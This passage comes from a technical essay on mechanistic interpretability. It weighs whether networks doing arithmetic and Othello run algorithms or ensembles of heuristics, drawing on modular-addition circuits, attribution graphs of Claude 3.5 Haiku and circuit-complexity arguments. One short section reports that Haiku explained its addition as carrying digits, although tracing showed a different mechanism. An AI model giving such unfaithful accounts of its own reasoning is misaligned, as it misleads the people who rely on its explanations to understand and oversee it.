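The detectors are what they call simple neurons. Before the ReLU, a simple neuron's input is

cos(2π*f*(*a* − *s*)/*n*) + cos(2π*f*(*b* − *t*)/*n*),

and its effect on the logit of candidate *c* is proportional to cos(2π*f*(*c* − *s* − *t*)/*n*). Three numbers describe it, the frequency *f* and the shifts *s* and *t*. Suppose that *n* = 113, *f* = 14, *s* = 90 and *t* = 60. The neuron responds most strongly to 90 + 60 and gives most support to 37. It gives almost as much to 29 and 45, a little less to 21 and 53, and some support to 57 of the 113 possible answers. That makes it far less selective than the neuron in Llama 3-8B for answers from 150 to 180. It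 also misses some problems with the same answer, such as 94 + 56, for which the network needs other neurons with the same frequency and different shifts.

The algorithm chooses a few frequencies at random, gives each a group of simple neurons with varied shifts, adds up the neurons' effects on the logits and picks the answer with the highest logit. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

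They also estimated how many frequencies it takes. Suppose that there are *m* of them, all with equal weight, so that the correct answer scores *m*. With probability at least *ρ*, every wrong answer falls short of it by more than *δm* if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1).

For *n* = 113, *ρ* = 0.9 and *δ* = 0.1, the right-hand side is (9.45 + 3.22) / 2.45 = 5.18, so six frequencies are enough. With 90% probability, the correct answer scores 6 and all the others score less than 5.4. For *n* = 4,999 the formula gives nine frequencies, even though the number of problems grows from 12,769 to about 25 million. The paper states this as a theorem, but the derivation in its appendix uses several approximations and is closer to an informal estimate. The paper also does not establish how many neurons each frequency needs.

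The estimate agrees well with what networks learn. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies for *n* = 113. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with values of *n* up to several thousand, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of *n* in Clock transformers, Pizza transformers and plain MLPs. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves, all ten networks at each setting still answered every problem correctly over a wide range of training settings. In later layers of the transformers, the fit needed waves in *a* + *b* as well as in *a* and *b* separately.

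The exception was MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable vectors for the numbers, which learned nearly all of the *n*/2 possible frequencies instead of a handful. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or trainable vectors removes the difference, but they don't know why.

This is the closest parallel to the heuristics in language models. In both cases, each neuron indicates only that the answer lies in a certain set, the sets of different neurons overlap, and the sum of the neurons' contributions singles out one number. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes the same observation about the adding neurons in Llama 3.1-8B, whose parallel computations are unambiguous only in combination. Because combining coarse detectors is itself the algorithm in modular addition, finding many such detectors in a network is not enough to show that it has no algorithm.

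### How much the template rules out

A template that covers the Clock, the Pizza and the permutation circuits might be broad enough to fit any mechanism. If any collection of overlapping detectors counted as an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, calling the heuristics in Llama an algorithm would only rename them.

The definition of an approximate coset is broad. It allows up to *n* steps, at which point the set can include every number. The numbers from 150 to 180 are an approximate coset with a step of 1. The numbers ending in 8 are another, with a step of 10 (and are an exact coset modulo 1,000). Two of the most common kinds of heuristic that Nikankin and colleagues found would therefore qualify. McCracken and colleagues concede in an appendix that any neuron following a wave satisfies their main theorem about cosets. For later layers, the theorem allows sums of approximate cosets,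 and a sum of enough waves can reproduce any pattern, including a lookup table.

The rest of the account supplies the restrictions. A simple neuron has to follow the same frequency in *a*, in *b* and in its effect on the answers, and its output has to peak at the sum of the two input shifts. A neuron that stored only 90 + 60 = 37 would fail this test, as would one that responded to an arbitrary scatter of numbers. The network as a whole must also use few frequencies. Researchers can measure all of this, and networks trained on modular addition mostly meet these requirements. For the language models the question remains open, because a list of the answers that activate a neuron doesn't show whether its response follows a wave. The formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's neurons tests this, and it preserved only about three quarters of the neurons' contribution. In Llama 3.1-8B,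 the arrows that Feucht and colleagues found add up as the template requires.

The template calls for some caution because of how McCracken and colleagues arrived at it. They had expected networks to learn the exact theorem when *n* has factors. With *n* = 66, networks did tend to learn frequencies that yield exact cosets, but a network often learned only one of these, along with others that do not. Since the two kinds of neuron behaved alike, the team widened the definition to include both. Because they widened it to fit these data, the fit gives it little support, and the growth in the number of frequencies is better evidence.

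Describing networks this abstractly also hides differences in how they fail. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, which explores a network of connections and can be implemented with different data structures. In the same way, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one strategy. But a Pizza dial fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, and a Clock dial doesn't. Someone who knew only the template could not predict those failures. Whether to count the Clock and the Pizza as one algorithm or two depends on whether the goal is to explain the correct answers or the mistakes.

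*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, makes a claim that is easier to test. The team compared the shapes that the neurons' inputs form when plotted for all pairs of numbers at one frequency. The shape has to be a disc, as in the Pizza, if the two shifts of each simple neuron are equal, and a torus, the surface of a ring, if they are independent. Across hundreds of networks, those with ordinary attention had the same disc as those with fixed attention, and so did the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Only MLPs that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, does not occur naturally.

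This doesn't fit easily with *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which trained networks on addition modulo 31 under several learning rules. All the networks had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, far above the 0.6 that Zhong and colleagues used as the upper limit for a Pizza. Adding Pizza terms to a description based on the Clock formula improved the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for an artificial Pizza. The two findings could both be right, because distance irrelevance measures the output, whereas the discs describe the input to the first layer of neurons. Yip and colleagues had shown how a network can start as a Pizza and end with the logits of a Clock. Networks that receive the two vectors side by side also tend to have a high distance irrelevance.

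The unified account also explains the looping and line-like representations that Zhong and colleagues had found in many networks and suspected were signs of further algorithms. McCracken and colleagues reproduced these shapes and found that each plot combined waves of two different frequencies. When both waves had the same frequency, the plot was a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) treats the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

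It is less certain that the account extends to other groups. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group, and they count the permutation results of Stander and colleagues as support. Modular addition has very little internal structure and permutations have a great deal, and the team has not tested the groups in between.

### An algorithm that forms before the accuracy jumps

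The Clock, a single procedure for modular addition, forms gradually during training. The heuristic neurons in Pythia-6.9B also took on their final roles gradually, but this alone does not show that the model learned many separate rules rather than a single procedure.

The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained showed grokking, a long delay between learning the training examples and solving new ones. The networks answered the training problems perfectly early on, but their accuracy on the test problems stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose steeply to nearly 100%. This makes it look as if the networks suddenly discovered the rule.

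To see what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues applied two measures to saved copies of the network, both based on the five frequencies the finished Clock uses. Restricted loss is the error after keeping only those frequencies in the logits, so it falls as the Clock improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training problems after removing those frequencies. Removing them does little harm to a network that has only memorized the answers, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the Clock. The two measures divide training into three phases.

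| Phase | Epochs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The network learns the training problems without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, while error on the test problems stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers disappear and error on the test problems drops suddenly |

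The Clock therefore developed over some 8,000 epochs without visibly affecting test performance. Nanda and colleagues attribute its growth to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The Clock solves the task with smaller weights than the stored answers require, so the penalty gradually shifts the network from the stored answers to the Clock. During this time, the same weights held both a partial lookup table and an unfinished algorithm, and there was no clear answer to which one the network "really" used.

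Chughtai and colleagues found the same three partly overlapping phases in networks that learned to combine group elements. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* divides the process slightly differently, into memorization and two phases of generalization, but also explains it by competition between reducing error and keeping the weights small.

Measures like these are limited, as Barez and colleagues point out, because researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Somebody who examined the network at epoch 5,000 without knowing the five frequencies could easily have missed the Clock. Nikankin and colleagues similarly worked backwards, taking the labels from the final version of Pythia and looking for the same neurons in earlier ones. They would have seen a growing number of neurons in their final roles whether those neurons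 were separate rules or parts of one procedure.

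## The case against a sharp third category: addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Partway through training, the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied held part of a lookup table and part of an algorithm in the same weights. Some researchers think finished networks are often mixed in this way too. On this view, one mechanism can be an algorithm, a lookup table and a set of heuristics at once, so an ensemble differs from the other two only in degree, or in how one chooses to describe it.

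The best evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. In March 2025, the company's researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59. Ameisen and colleagues described the tracing method and the addition circuit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what parts of the circuit do in texts that are not about arithmetic.

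### How attribution graphs work

To get features with recognizable meanings, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLP layers. The largest version has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Replacing the MLP neurons with these features gives a replacement model. For each prompt, the researchers copied Haiku's attention patterns and added corrections for the transcoder's errors, so that the replacement model gave exactly the same answer as Haiku.

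An attribution graph maps how the replacement model gets from one prompt to one answer. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible next tokens. An arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

*a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ,

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the weight of the connection on that prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so one can see which earlier features made it active. A full graph is too large to read. Pruning removes about nine in ten nodes at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained, and the researchers then group similar features by hand. The result is a hypothesis about Haiku, which they test by changing the activity of the same features in Haiku itself.

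Addition suits this method because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues ran them all and plotted each feature's activity for every pair. On these plots, a feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal stripe, and a feature for particular last digits appears as a grid.

### Two routes to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for sums near 92. A separate pathway handles the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Another pathway, of intermediate precision, sharpens the estimate. Near the end of the network, the pathways together activate a feature for sums ending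 in 95, and the model answers 95.

To check that the pathways are separate, Ameisen and colleagues set one group of features at a time to the negative of its original activity.

| Features reversed | Answer |
|---|---|
| Number ends in 6 | 98 |
| Number ends in 9 | 91 |
| The pair 6 and 9 | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

Reversing either of the first two shut down the digit pathway but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Reversing the features for the size of a number did the opposite. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The answer 98 would fit the model adding 9 to 9, but by the same reasoning the second row should be 92.

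"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" calls the feature for 6 and 9 a "lookup table" feature. The table needs only 55 entries, one for each pair of digits regardless of order, and the entry for 6 and 9 applies to 200 sums of two numbers below 100. Column addition uses the same table, so finding stored entries in a network is not evidence against an algorithm. The labels in the neuron studies also blur the line between entries and heuristics. Naganna and colleagues count even a neuron for one exact value as a heuristic, although such a neuron is hard to tell from a table entry.

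Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such entries at all. Before the network applies a threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one contribution from each number, *f*(*a*, *b*) = *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*). It follows that

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4).

Suppose each number in an addition problem contributes separately to a feature's input, and the feature is active whenever the total input is positive. If the feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two problems add up to a positive number. The problems 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same numbers in the same positions, so their inputs add up to the same positive number, and the feature must respond to at least one of them. No such feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The network first has to recognize particular combinations, and a later feature can then pool the ones that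 make 5.

The circuit thus stores digit pairs like a table, estimates size like a heuristic, and combines the two by a method that works for many different sums. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers, and Ameisen and colleagues see "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". But they also suggest moving from a "bag of heuristics" to a "graph of heuristics", because the features build on one another. A plain collection of votes would not have shared intermediate results like the estimate near 92 and the last digit 5.

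Ameisen and colleagues see the pathways as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed. The match is imperfect because some important features, such as those for sums that begin with 9, do not follow a wave pattern.

### When two rough rules give an exact answer

A rough estimate and a last digit can together determine a sum exactly. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and 95 is the one closest to an estimate of 92. It is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. In general, let *s* be the true sum and *e* the estimate. If

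|*e* − *s*| < 5,

then any other number with the same last digit is at least 10 away from *s*, and so more than 5 away from *e*. The number nearest to *e* with the right last digit is therefore always *s*.

Without this bound, the method can fail. For example, it works if the estimate rounds both numbers to the nearest five, but it can give the wrong sum if the estimate rounds them to the nearest ten.

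| Problem | Last digit | Rounded to fives | Answer | Rounded to tens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 5 | 35 + 60 = 95 | 95 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 95 or 105 |
| 36 + 57 | 3 | 35 + 55 = 90 | 93 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 103 |

Rounding to fives moves each number by at most 2, so the estimate is off by at most 4 and every answer is right. Rounding to tens can move each number by 5, so the estimate can be off by as much as 10. For 36 + 59, the estimate is 100, halfway between the candidates 95 and 105. For 36 + 57, it is also 100, which is closer to 103 than to the correct answer, 93.

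The two methods have the same parts and differ only in how large the estimate's error can be. The first is a correct procedure for addition, but Sasaki and colleagues would call the second a heuristic, because their definition requires only one wrong answer. In this case, at least, what separates an algorithm from a heuristic is a threshold on a continuous scale, the size of the possible error.

When the researchers reversed the 6-and-9 feature, the answers spread over a range of about 5, so the rest of the network had located this sum closely enough to separate 95 from 85 and 105. This gives a hint about whether Haiku's mechanism is exact, but calling it exact would require showing the same for all 10,000 sums. The network also adds up scores instead of measuring distances, so the right answer has to outscore the numbers ten above and ten below it.

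The bound becomes harder to meet as numbers grow, a limit that column addition doesn't have. Being within 5 allows an error of 5% for a sum near 100, but only 0.5% for a sum near 1,000.

### The same table entry in other texts

Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-and-9 feature active in many texts that contain no arithmetic problem. In one, a table of astronomical measurements, earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. A new period began at minute 6, and the feature was active where the model had to predict the end time, minute 45.

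Another text was a list of scientific references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's prediction of the year, they found five features that also appeared in the graphs for simple sums. These worked together with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

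To test whether the model relied on the table entry, researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with the one for 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Most of the effect passed through later features for the sum, as one would expect of an intermediate step.

The model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step in a longer calculation. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9. But other features indicate that the expression continues, and later parts of the network use the 9 in the multiplication, so the model correctly answers 27.

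A stored entry can therefore be nearly as general as a step in an algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues do not explain how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition, or how it determines which numbers to add.

Haiku's own explanation of its method was wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had reached 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for that prompt contained the same estimates and table entries as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process.

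### What the tracing method can get wrong

These findings come from cases selected because the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why information moves from one token to another.

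Labelling features is also difficult. When Ameisen and colleagues had only examples of text to go by, they took a feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They mistook a table entry for a general result, and the difference between the two is the point at issue. Most topics have no equivalent of the 10,000 sums to check a label against.

The transcoder may also add table entries that the original model lacks. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) trains transcoders to imitate a function that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When one particular combination of inputs made up 5% of the training examples, the transcoder learned a feature for that combination alone, although the function treats it like any other. Training rewards a transcoder for using few features at a time, and this one feature replaces the three general ones that the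 combination would otherwise need.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related fault in the type of transcoder that Anthropic used for Haiku. In a small network built to work in two steps, the transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but skipped the intermediate step, mapping the inputs directly to the final output, much like a lookup table.

The interventions on Haiku offer some protection, because they change the activity of the original model. The change from 1995 to 1998 shows that the swapped activity carries information about the last digit, but not that Haiku stores each pair of digits as a separate entry.

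Olah adds that one mechanism can have several accurate descriptions. For example, a network might represent a quantity along a continuous curve that many separate features could approximate well. A helix representing numbers might then appear as a list of ranges and last digits, and whether it looked like an algorithm or a bag of heuristics would depend partly on the tool used to study it.

### Heuristics in psychology

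Psychologists who study human decisions don't treat heuristics and algorithms as opposites. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2015), in *Decision Making*, define a heuristic as a strategy that ignores part of the information in order to decide more accurately, quickly and frugally than more complex methods. They describe heuristics by three building blocks: a search rule for where to look for information, a stopping rule for when to stop looking, and a decision rule for how to choose.

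One example is take-the-best, which picks the larger of two things. Suppose somebody wants to know which of two cities has more people, and considers being a capital the most reliable cue and having a major airport the next most reliable. If neither city is a capital, they compare airports. If only one has a major airport, they choose that city without checking any other cues. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, present take-the-best as one of "a family of algorithms". *Simon's scissors* (2024) uses a looser definition, in which heuristics can be either computational algorithms or qualitative rules.

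Take-the-best is short and general, but unlike column addition, it doesn't guarantee the right answer. It is an algorithm only in the looser sense of an explicit procedure. Heuristics are not by definition less accurate than complex methods, though. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) argue in *Heuristic decision making* that how well heuristics work is an empirical question. For instance, experienced managers count customers who have bought something in the past nine months as active. This rule predicted purchases more accurately than a statistical model with four quantities to estimate from past data. Estimates from limited data vary from sample to sample, and the managers' rule avoids that source of error because it has nothing to estimate.

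The comparison with neural networks is imperfect because take-the-best ignores every cue after the first one that separates the two options, while a heuristic ensemble adds up all its cues. In that respect, an ensemble is closer to linear regression, one of the methods that Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier contrast with take-the-best. Under the psychological definition, a single rule can be both a heuristic and an algorithm, but the definition leaves open whether hundreds of such rules, added together, form one algorithm.

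### The hypothesis that heuristics are all there is

In *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sodium (2024) extends the idea to everything a neural network does. Sodium defines a heuristic as any simple, local and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data and whose output later layers can use. The definition includes arithmetic operations and lookups, so it covers table entries and the steps of an algorithm as well as rules of thumb. On this view, networks handle new situations by combining their heuristics in new ways.

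Sodium suggests that heuristics carry out any search or planning that models do. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether the chess network Leela looks several moves ahead or has learned patterns that span several moves. Sodium expects a set of heuristics to describe the network in either case.

This flexibility is also the main weakness of the hypothesis, as Sodium acknowledges. If the number of heuristics is unlimited, one can break down almost any computation into them, so some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable. The evidence is also skewed, because researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complex structures. Sodium considers the claim that people will be able to understand the resulting explanations more testable.

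A commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because a computer made of billions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is easy to understand. The commenter suggested limits that would turn the idea into a real hypothesis, such as each heuristic depending on fewer than five earlier ones, or a model containing fewer than 50 layers of heuristics. Sodium preferred to do more empirical work before committing to any limits.

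Another commenter argued that language models have general procedures as well as heuristics, and cited tests of GPT-4 on ciphers that shift every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common, so a model that relied only on rules for familiar cases should do best there. GPT-4's accuracy did jump at 13, but it was also higher for small shifts than for large ones, as one would expect from a procedure that can go wrong at each step.

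Sodium answered that the model might have one heuristic that turns *a* into *b*, another that turns *b* into *c*, and so on, with a limited ability to chain them. Sodium conceded that such a set might fit the commenter's definition of an algorithm, at which point the two were using different names for much the same mechanism.

### Different mechanisms, different mistakes

Defenders of a separate category can grant that the boundaries are blurred. A difference of degree is still worth naming if it predicts different failures. Here is how four ways of adding two-digit numbers would fail.

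| Mechanism | Fault | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Table of complete problems | The entry for 36 + 59 is missing | That sum only |
| Table of last digits with an estimate | The entry for 6 and 9 is missing | Up to 200 sums, all with those last digits |
| Table of last digits with an estimate | The estimate is off by more than 5 | Off by 10 or more, in either direction |
| Column addition | The carry is lost | 10 too low, only where the last digits add up to 10 or more |

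The differences matter most on unfamiliar inputs, since, as Olah notes, mechanisms that agree on the training data may generalize differently beyond it.

Sasaki and colleagues take a similar approach in their study of how language models compare quantities. They judge candidate explanations by how well each predicts a model's answers and by whether the model responds to interventions as the explanation implies, without claiming to have identified the model's one true algorithm.

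Psychologists also keep the category of heuristics because it is useful for prediction. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier describe heuristics as specific to certain environments and try to determine which heuristics suit which environments. For example, take-the-best tends to predict better than linear regression when the outcome is fairly uncertain and the cues overlap a good deal.

Such predictions have had mixed success for heuristic ensembles in language models. Nikankin and colleagues could predict which neurons the model would need for a sum, but they could not use the number of heuristics that applied to predict whether the model would solve it.

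## Whether a short rule generates the heuristics

If a heuristic ensemble is a category of its own, listing its rules one by one should be about the shortest way to describe it. If it is an algorithm that researchers have not yet recognized, a much shorter description should generate the whole list. The 47 rules that solve every subtraction with an answer up to 999 have such a description: there is one rule for each range of thirty numbers, one for each last digit and one for each remainder after division by 3. The rules that networks learn may or may not have one.

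### A fast adder made of local checks

A commenter on the 2024 Othello study argued that any algorithm will look like a mass of small local rules if it runs fast and in parallel, and gave the example of a circuit that adds binary numbers.

Column addition is slow because each carry depends on the one before it. A faster circuit works out all the carries at once. Number the positions from the right, starting at 0. Position *i* generates a carry (G*ᵢ*) if both of its digits are 1, and it propagates a carry from its right (P*ᵢ*) if exactly one of them is 1. The carries out of the first three positions are then

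C₁ = G₀

C₂ = G₁ or (P₁ and G₀)

C₃ = G₂ or (P₂ and G₁) or (P₂ and P₁ and G₀).

*Addition Limits*, a set of lecture notes, gives the same formulas with an extra term for a carry that enters from outside. No formula uses the carry from another position, so the circuit can compute all the carries at the same time. For example, 3 + 5 is 011 + 101 in binary. Position 0 generates a carry, and positions 1 and 2 propagate it, so all three carries are 1. A digit of the answer is 1 if the position propagates or receives a carry, but not both. All three digits are therefore 0, and putting the last carry in front gives 1000, which is 8.

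Someone examining this circuit gate by gate would find detectors such as "position 0 generates a carry and positions 1 and 2 propagate it", but nothing that looks like a procedure for adding. There are six such detectors for three-digit numbers and 2,080 for 64-digit numbers. Yet one short rule generates them all: a carry leaves a position if that position generates it, or if a position to its right generates it and the positions it passes through, including the one it leaves, all propagate it.

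This speed requires gates with many inputs, up to 64 for the longest check in the 64-digit adder. With two-input gates, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the number of digits. A neural network can easily implement wide gates, though, since a single neuron adds up thousands of inputs.

The commenter made the same point about Othello. A programmer would check for legal moves with a few nested loops. When the program runs, the processor performs a long series of local checks. Only the order of these checks still reflects the loops, and on parallel hardware that order is lost too.

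### Uniform and non-uniform circuits

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so an adder for 64-digit numbers can't add 65-digit ones. Theorists therefore study circuit families, which contain one circuit for each input size. The circuits in a family need not resemble one another. *Computational Complexity* (2019), a set of lecture slides from Oxford, shows that this freedom lets a family of small circuits solve problems that no computer program can.

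For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. But suppose we number all programs and let the circuit for inputs of size *n* give a fixed answer, "yes" if program *n* stops and "no" if it doesn't. Each circuit is trivial and the family is always right. Nobody can build the family, because choosing the circuits would require solving the original problem. Such a family is non-uniform and amounts to an infinite lookup table.

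A circuit family is uniform if a single program can construct the circuit for any given size. The slides also limit the program's memory. The adder meets this condition. The commenter suggested that a parallel algorithm is a finite description that generates a fast circuit for every size.

The definition doesn't transfer directly to a trained network, which has only one size. A program can generate any single circuit by printing its gates one at a time. The relevant measure for a network is therefore how much shorter the generating description is than a list of the parts.

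### One rule and 1,036 patterns

The rule for legal moves in Othello is short: an empty square must be followed in a straight line by one or more of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. One can calculate the number of patterns from this rule.

In a row of eight squares, the empty square and the player's own disc are between two and seven squares apart. A pair two squares apart fits in six places, a pair three apart in five, and so on, and either end can be the empty one. That makes

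2 × (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 42

patterns per row. The eight rows and eight columns together have 16 × 42 = 672. Diagonals vary in length, and those with fewer than three squares have no room for a pattern.

| Squares in the diagonal | Patterns in each | Number of diagonals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| 6 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 7 | 30 | 4 | 120 |
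| 8 | 42 | 2 | 84 |
| All | | 26 − 4 = 22 | 364 |

The sum is 672 + 364 = 1,036, the number the 2024 team reported. For a 6×6 board, the same rule gives 360. By the commenter's standard, a network with a perfect detector for each pattern would be running an algorithm in parallel.

76 of these patterns never occur, because their empty square is one of the four in the centre, which have discs on them from the start. If the team counted these patterns in its percentages, they make up most of the roughly 97 for which it found no good neuron.

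### The ideal rules and the learned ones

All of this describes what a perfect player would check, but the network may have learned something else. Children, for example, can learn the multiplication table by heart even though a short rule generates it.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a way to keep the two apart. They measure an explanation of a network by its description length, which has two parts:

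total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections that make it match the network.

Listing the 1,036 Othello patterns separately means specifying the contents of 4,648 squares. At 8 bits each (six for the square and two for whether it is empty, "mine" or "theirs"), this takes about 37,000 bits. A program for the flanking rule might take roughly 1,000. If the network simply lacks 97 of the patterns, identifying them by number, at 11 bits each, adds 1,067 bits. This correction roughly doubles the length of the rule, but the total is still less than a tenth of the length of the list.

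But suppose the network's detector for each pattern has its own reliability, strength and side effects, and describing these takes ten 8-bit numbers per pattern. Both accounts then need another 83,000 bits, so the rule shortens the total by only about 30%. Nobody has measured how irregular the real detectors are.

Gauderis and colleagues also suggest fixing in advance how closely an explanation has to match the network, then looking for the shortest one that does. The flanking rule might be enough for Othello-GPT if the tolerance is loose, but under a strict tolerance the explanation would also have to cover the irregularities, and the network could look more like a list. Two researchers who choose different tolerances could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the network has an algorithm.

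In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar directly tested a short schema for the earlier step, in which the network works out the colours of the discs. Each rule in the schema specifies a direction, the number of discs to flip, and the disc at the far end that completes the capture. One neuron that fit the schema well appeared to respond to moves at F5, G6 or H7 that captured a diagonal line of discs ending at C2. But most rules had few or no matching neurons, while some had a great many.

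Maar then kept only the neurons whose rules applied to the current move and set the others to their average activation. This predicted the network's flips no better than averaging every neuron, except in later layers, where the criterion kept many neurons. Maar considers this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, but says the code may have contained a bug. The failure counts as much against a collection of these particular rules as against a schema that generates them.

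### A test based on symmetry

Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change Othello's rules. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) used this symmetry to enlarge a collection of positions from human games, adding seven rotations and reflections of each. The symmetry could also help show whether a network's heuristics have a common source.

Swapping rows and columns turns the pattern "A4 empty, B4 and C4 theirs, D4 mine" into "D1 empty, D2 and D3 theirs, D4 mine". If one short rule generates the detectors, the network should recognize both patterns about equally well. If it learned each detector separately, it might recognize one pattern well and the other poorly.

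The comparison has to account for how often each pattern appears in training. The four opening discs form two diagonal pairs, one black and one white. A half-turn or a reflection across either long diagonal preserves this arrangement, but the other rotations and reflections swap the colours. Patterns related by the colour-preserving symmetries occur equally often in random games, so comparing them is fairest. A large difference in accuracy between them would be strong evidence against a shared rule, but equal accuracy would be weaker evidence for one, because equal amounts of training could also produce separate rules of equal quality.

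A stronger version would compare the mechanisms themselves. Singh and colleagues released the decision trees they fitted to Othello-GPT's neurons. One could reflect the squares that a tree tests, then look for another neuron whose tree matches the result. If most trees turned out to be reflections or rotations of a few originals, the collection would have a short description even though the network stores every copy. The published ablation results don't show whether this is the case, because Singh and colleagues averaged them over 48 or 60 squares.

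### Why a transformer may have no step-by-step method

Another participant in the discussion of the Othello study doubted that a transformer could run a tidier procedure. The obvious one updates the finished board from the previous move. Suppose the network finishes each board in layer 5. At the next move, layers up to and including layer 5 can read only unfinished boards from earlier moves. Layer 6 can read the finished board, but the network needs the new board by the end of layer 5.

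This rules out a module solely responsible for flips, because such a module would need its own earlier results as input. The network has to work with boards that are probably but not certainly right, and heuristics that later layers correct produce such boards.

*othello gpt 1* (2025), a blog post about a model for 6×6 boards, reports that about five layers seem to be enough to work out the board, while replaying the game would take 31. The post suggests that the model computes simple properties of every square in parallel and later combines them using conditions such as "only empty squares can be legal moves".

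Still, heuristics are not the only alternative to working step by step. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes an exact parallel method for a task in which a model has to combine a long series of permutations. Instead of applying them in order, the model can combine neighbours in pairs and then combine the results, because

*a*₀*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ = (*a*₀*a*₁)(*a*₂*a*₃).

Each round doubles the number of permutations covered, so combining 60 permutations would take six rounds, and Othello-GPT has eight layers. But the method relies on two permutations combining into another permutation that is no harder to write down. The combined effect of two Othello moves depends on the discs already on the board, and the effect becomes more complicated with more moves. It is unclear whether any similar shortcut exists for Othello.

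Training may not find a robust shortcut even where exact ones exist. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that transformers can replace many kinds of sequential computation with a few parallel layers. In experiments, the shortcuts that transformers learned were almost perfect on inputs like those in training but unreliable on other inputs.

The participant also questioned whether using the same rule for every square would be any simpler for a transformer. The network can't loop over the squares, so it would have to repeat the same check for many squares within a single pass. Storing a separate detector for each square may be no more complex. Someone agreed in a reply that Othello-GPT might already be close to the best solution for its architecture. If so, the separate detectors are better evidence about transformers than about whether the solution is an algorithm.

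### Why the number of weights is misleading

The size of a network is a poor guide to the description length of what it learned. Each neuron in Llama 3-8B has two vectors for reading its input and one for writing its output, with 4,096 weights apiece. The 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues examined for each operation therefore have

3,200 × 3 × 4,096 = 39,321,600 weights.

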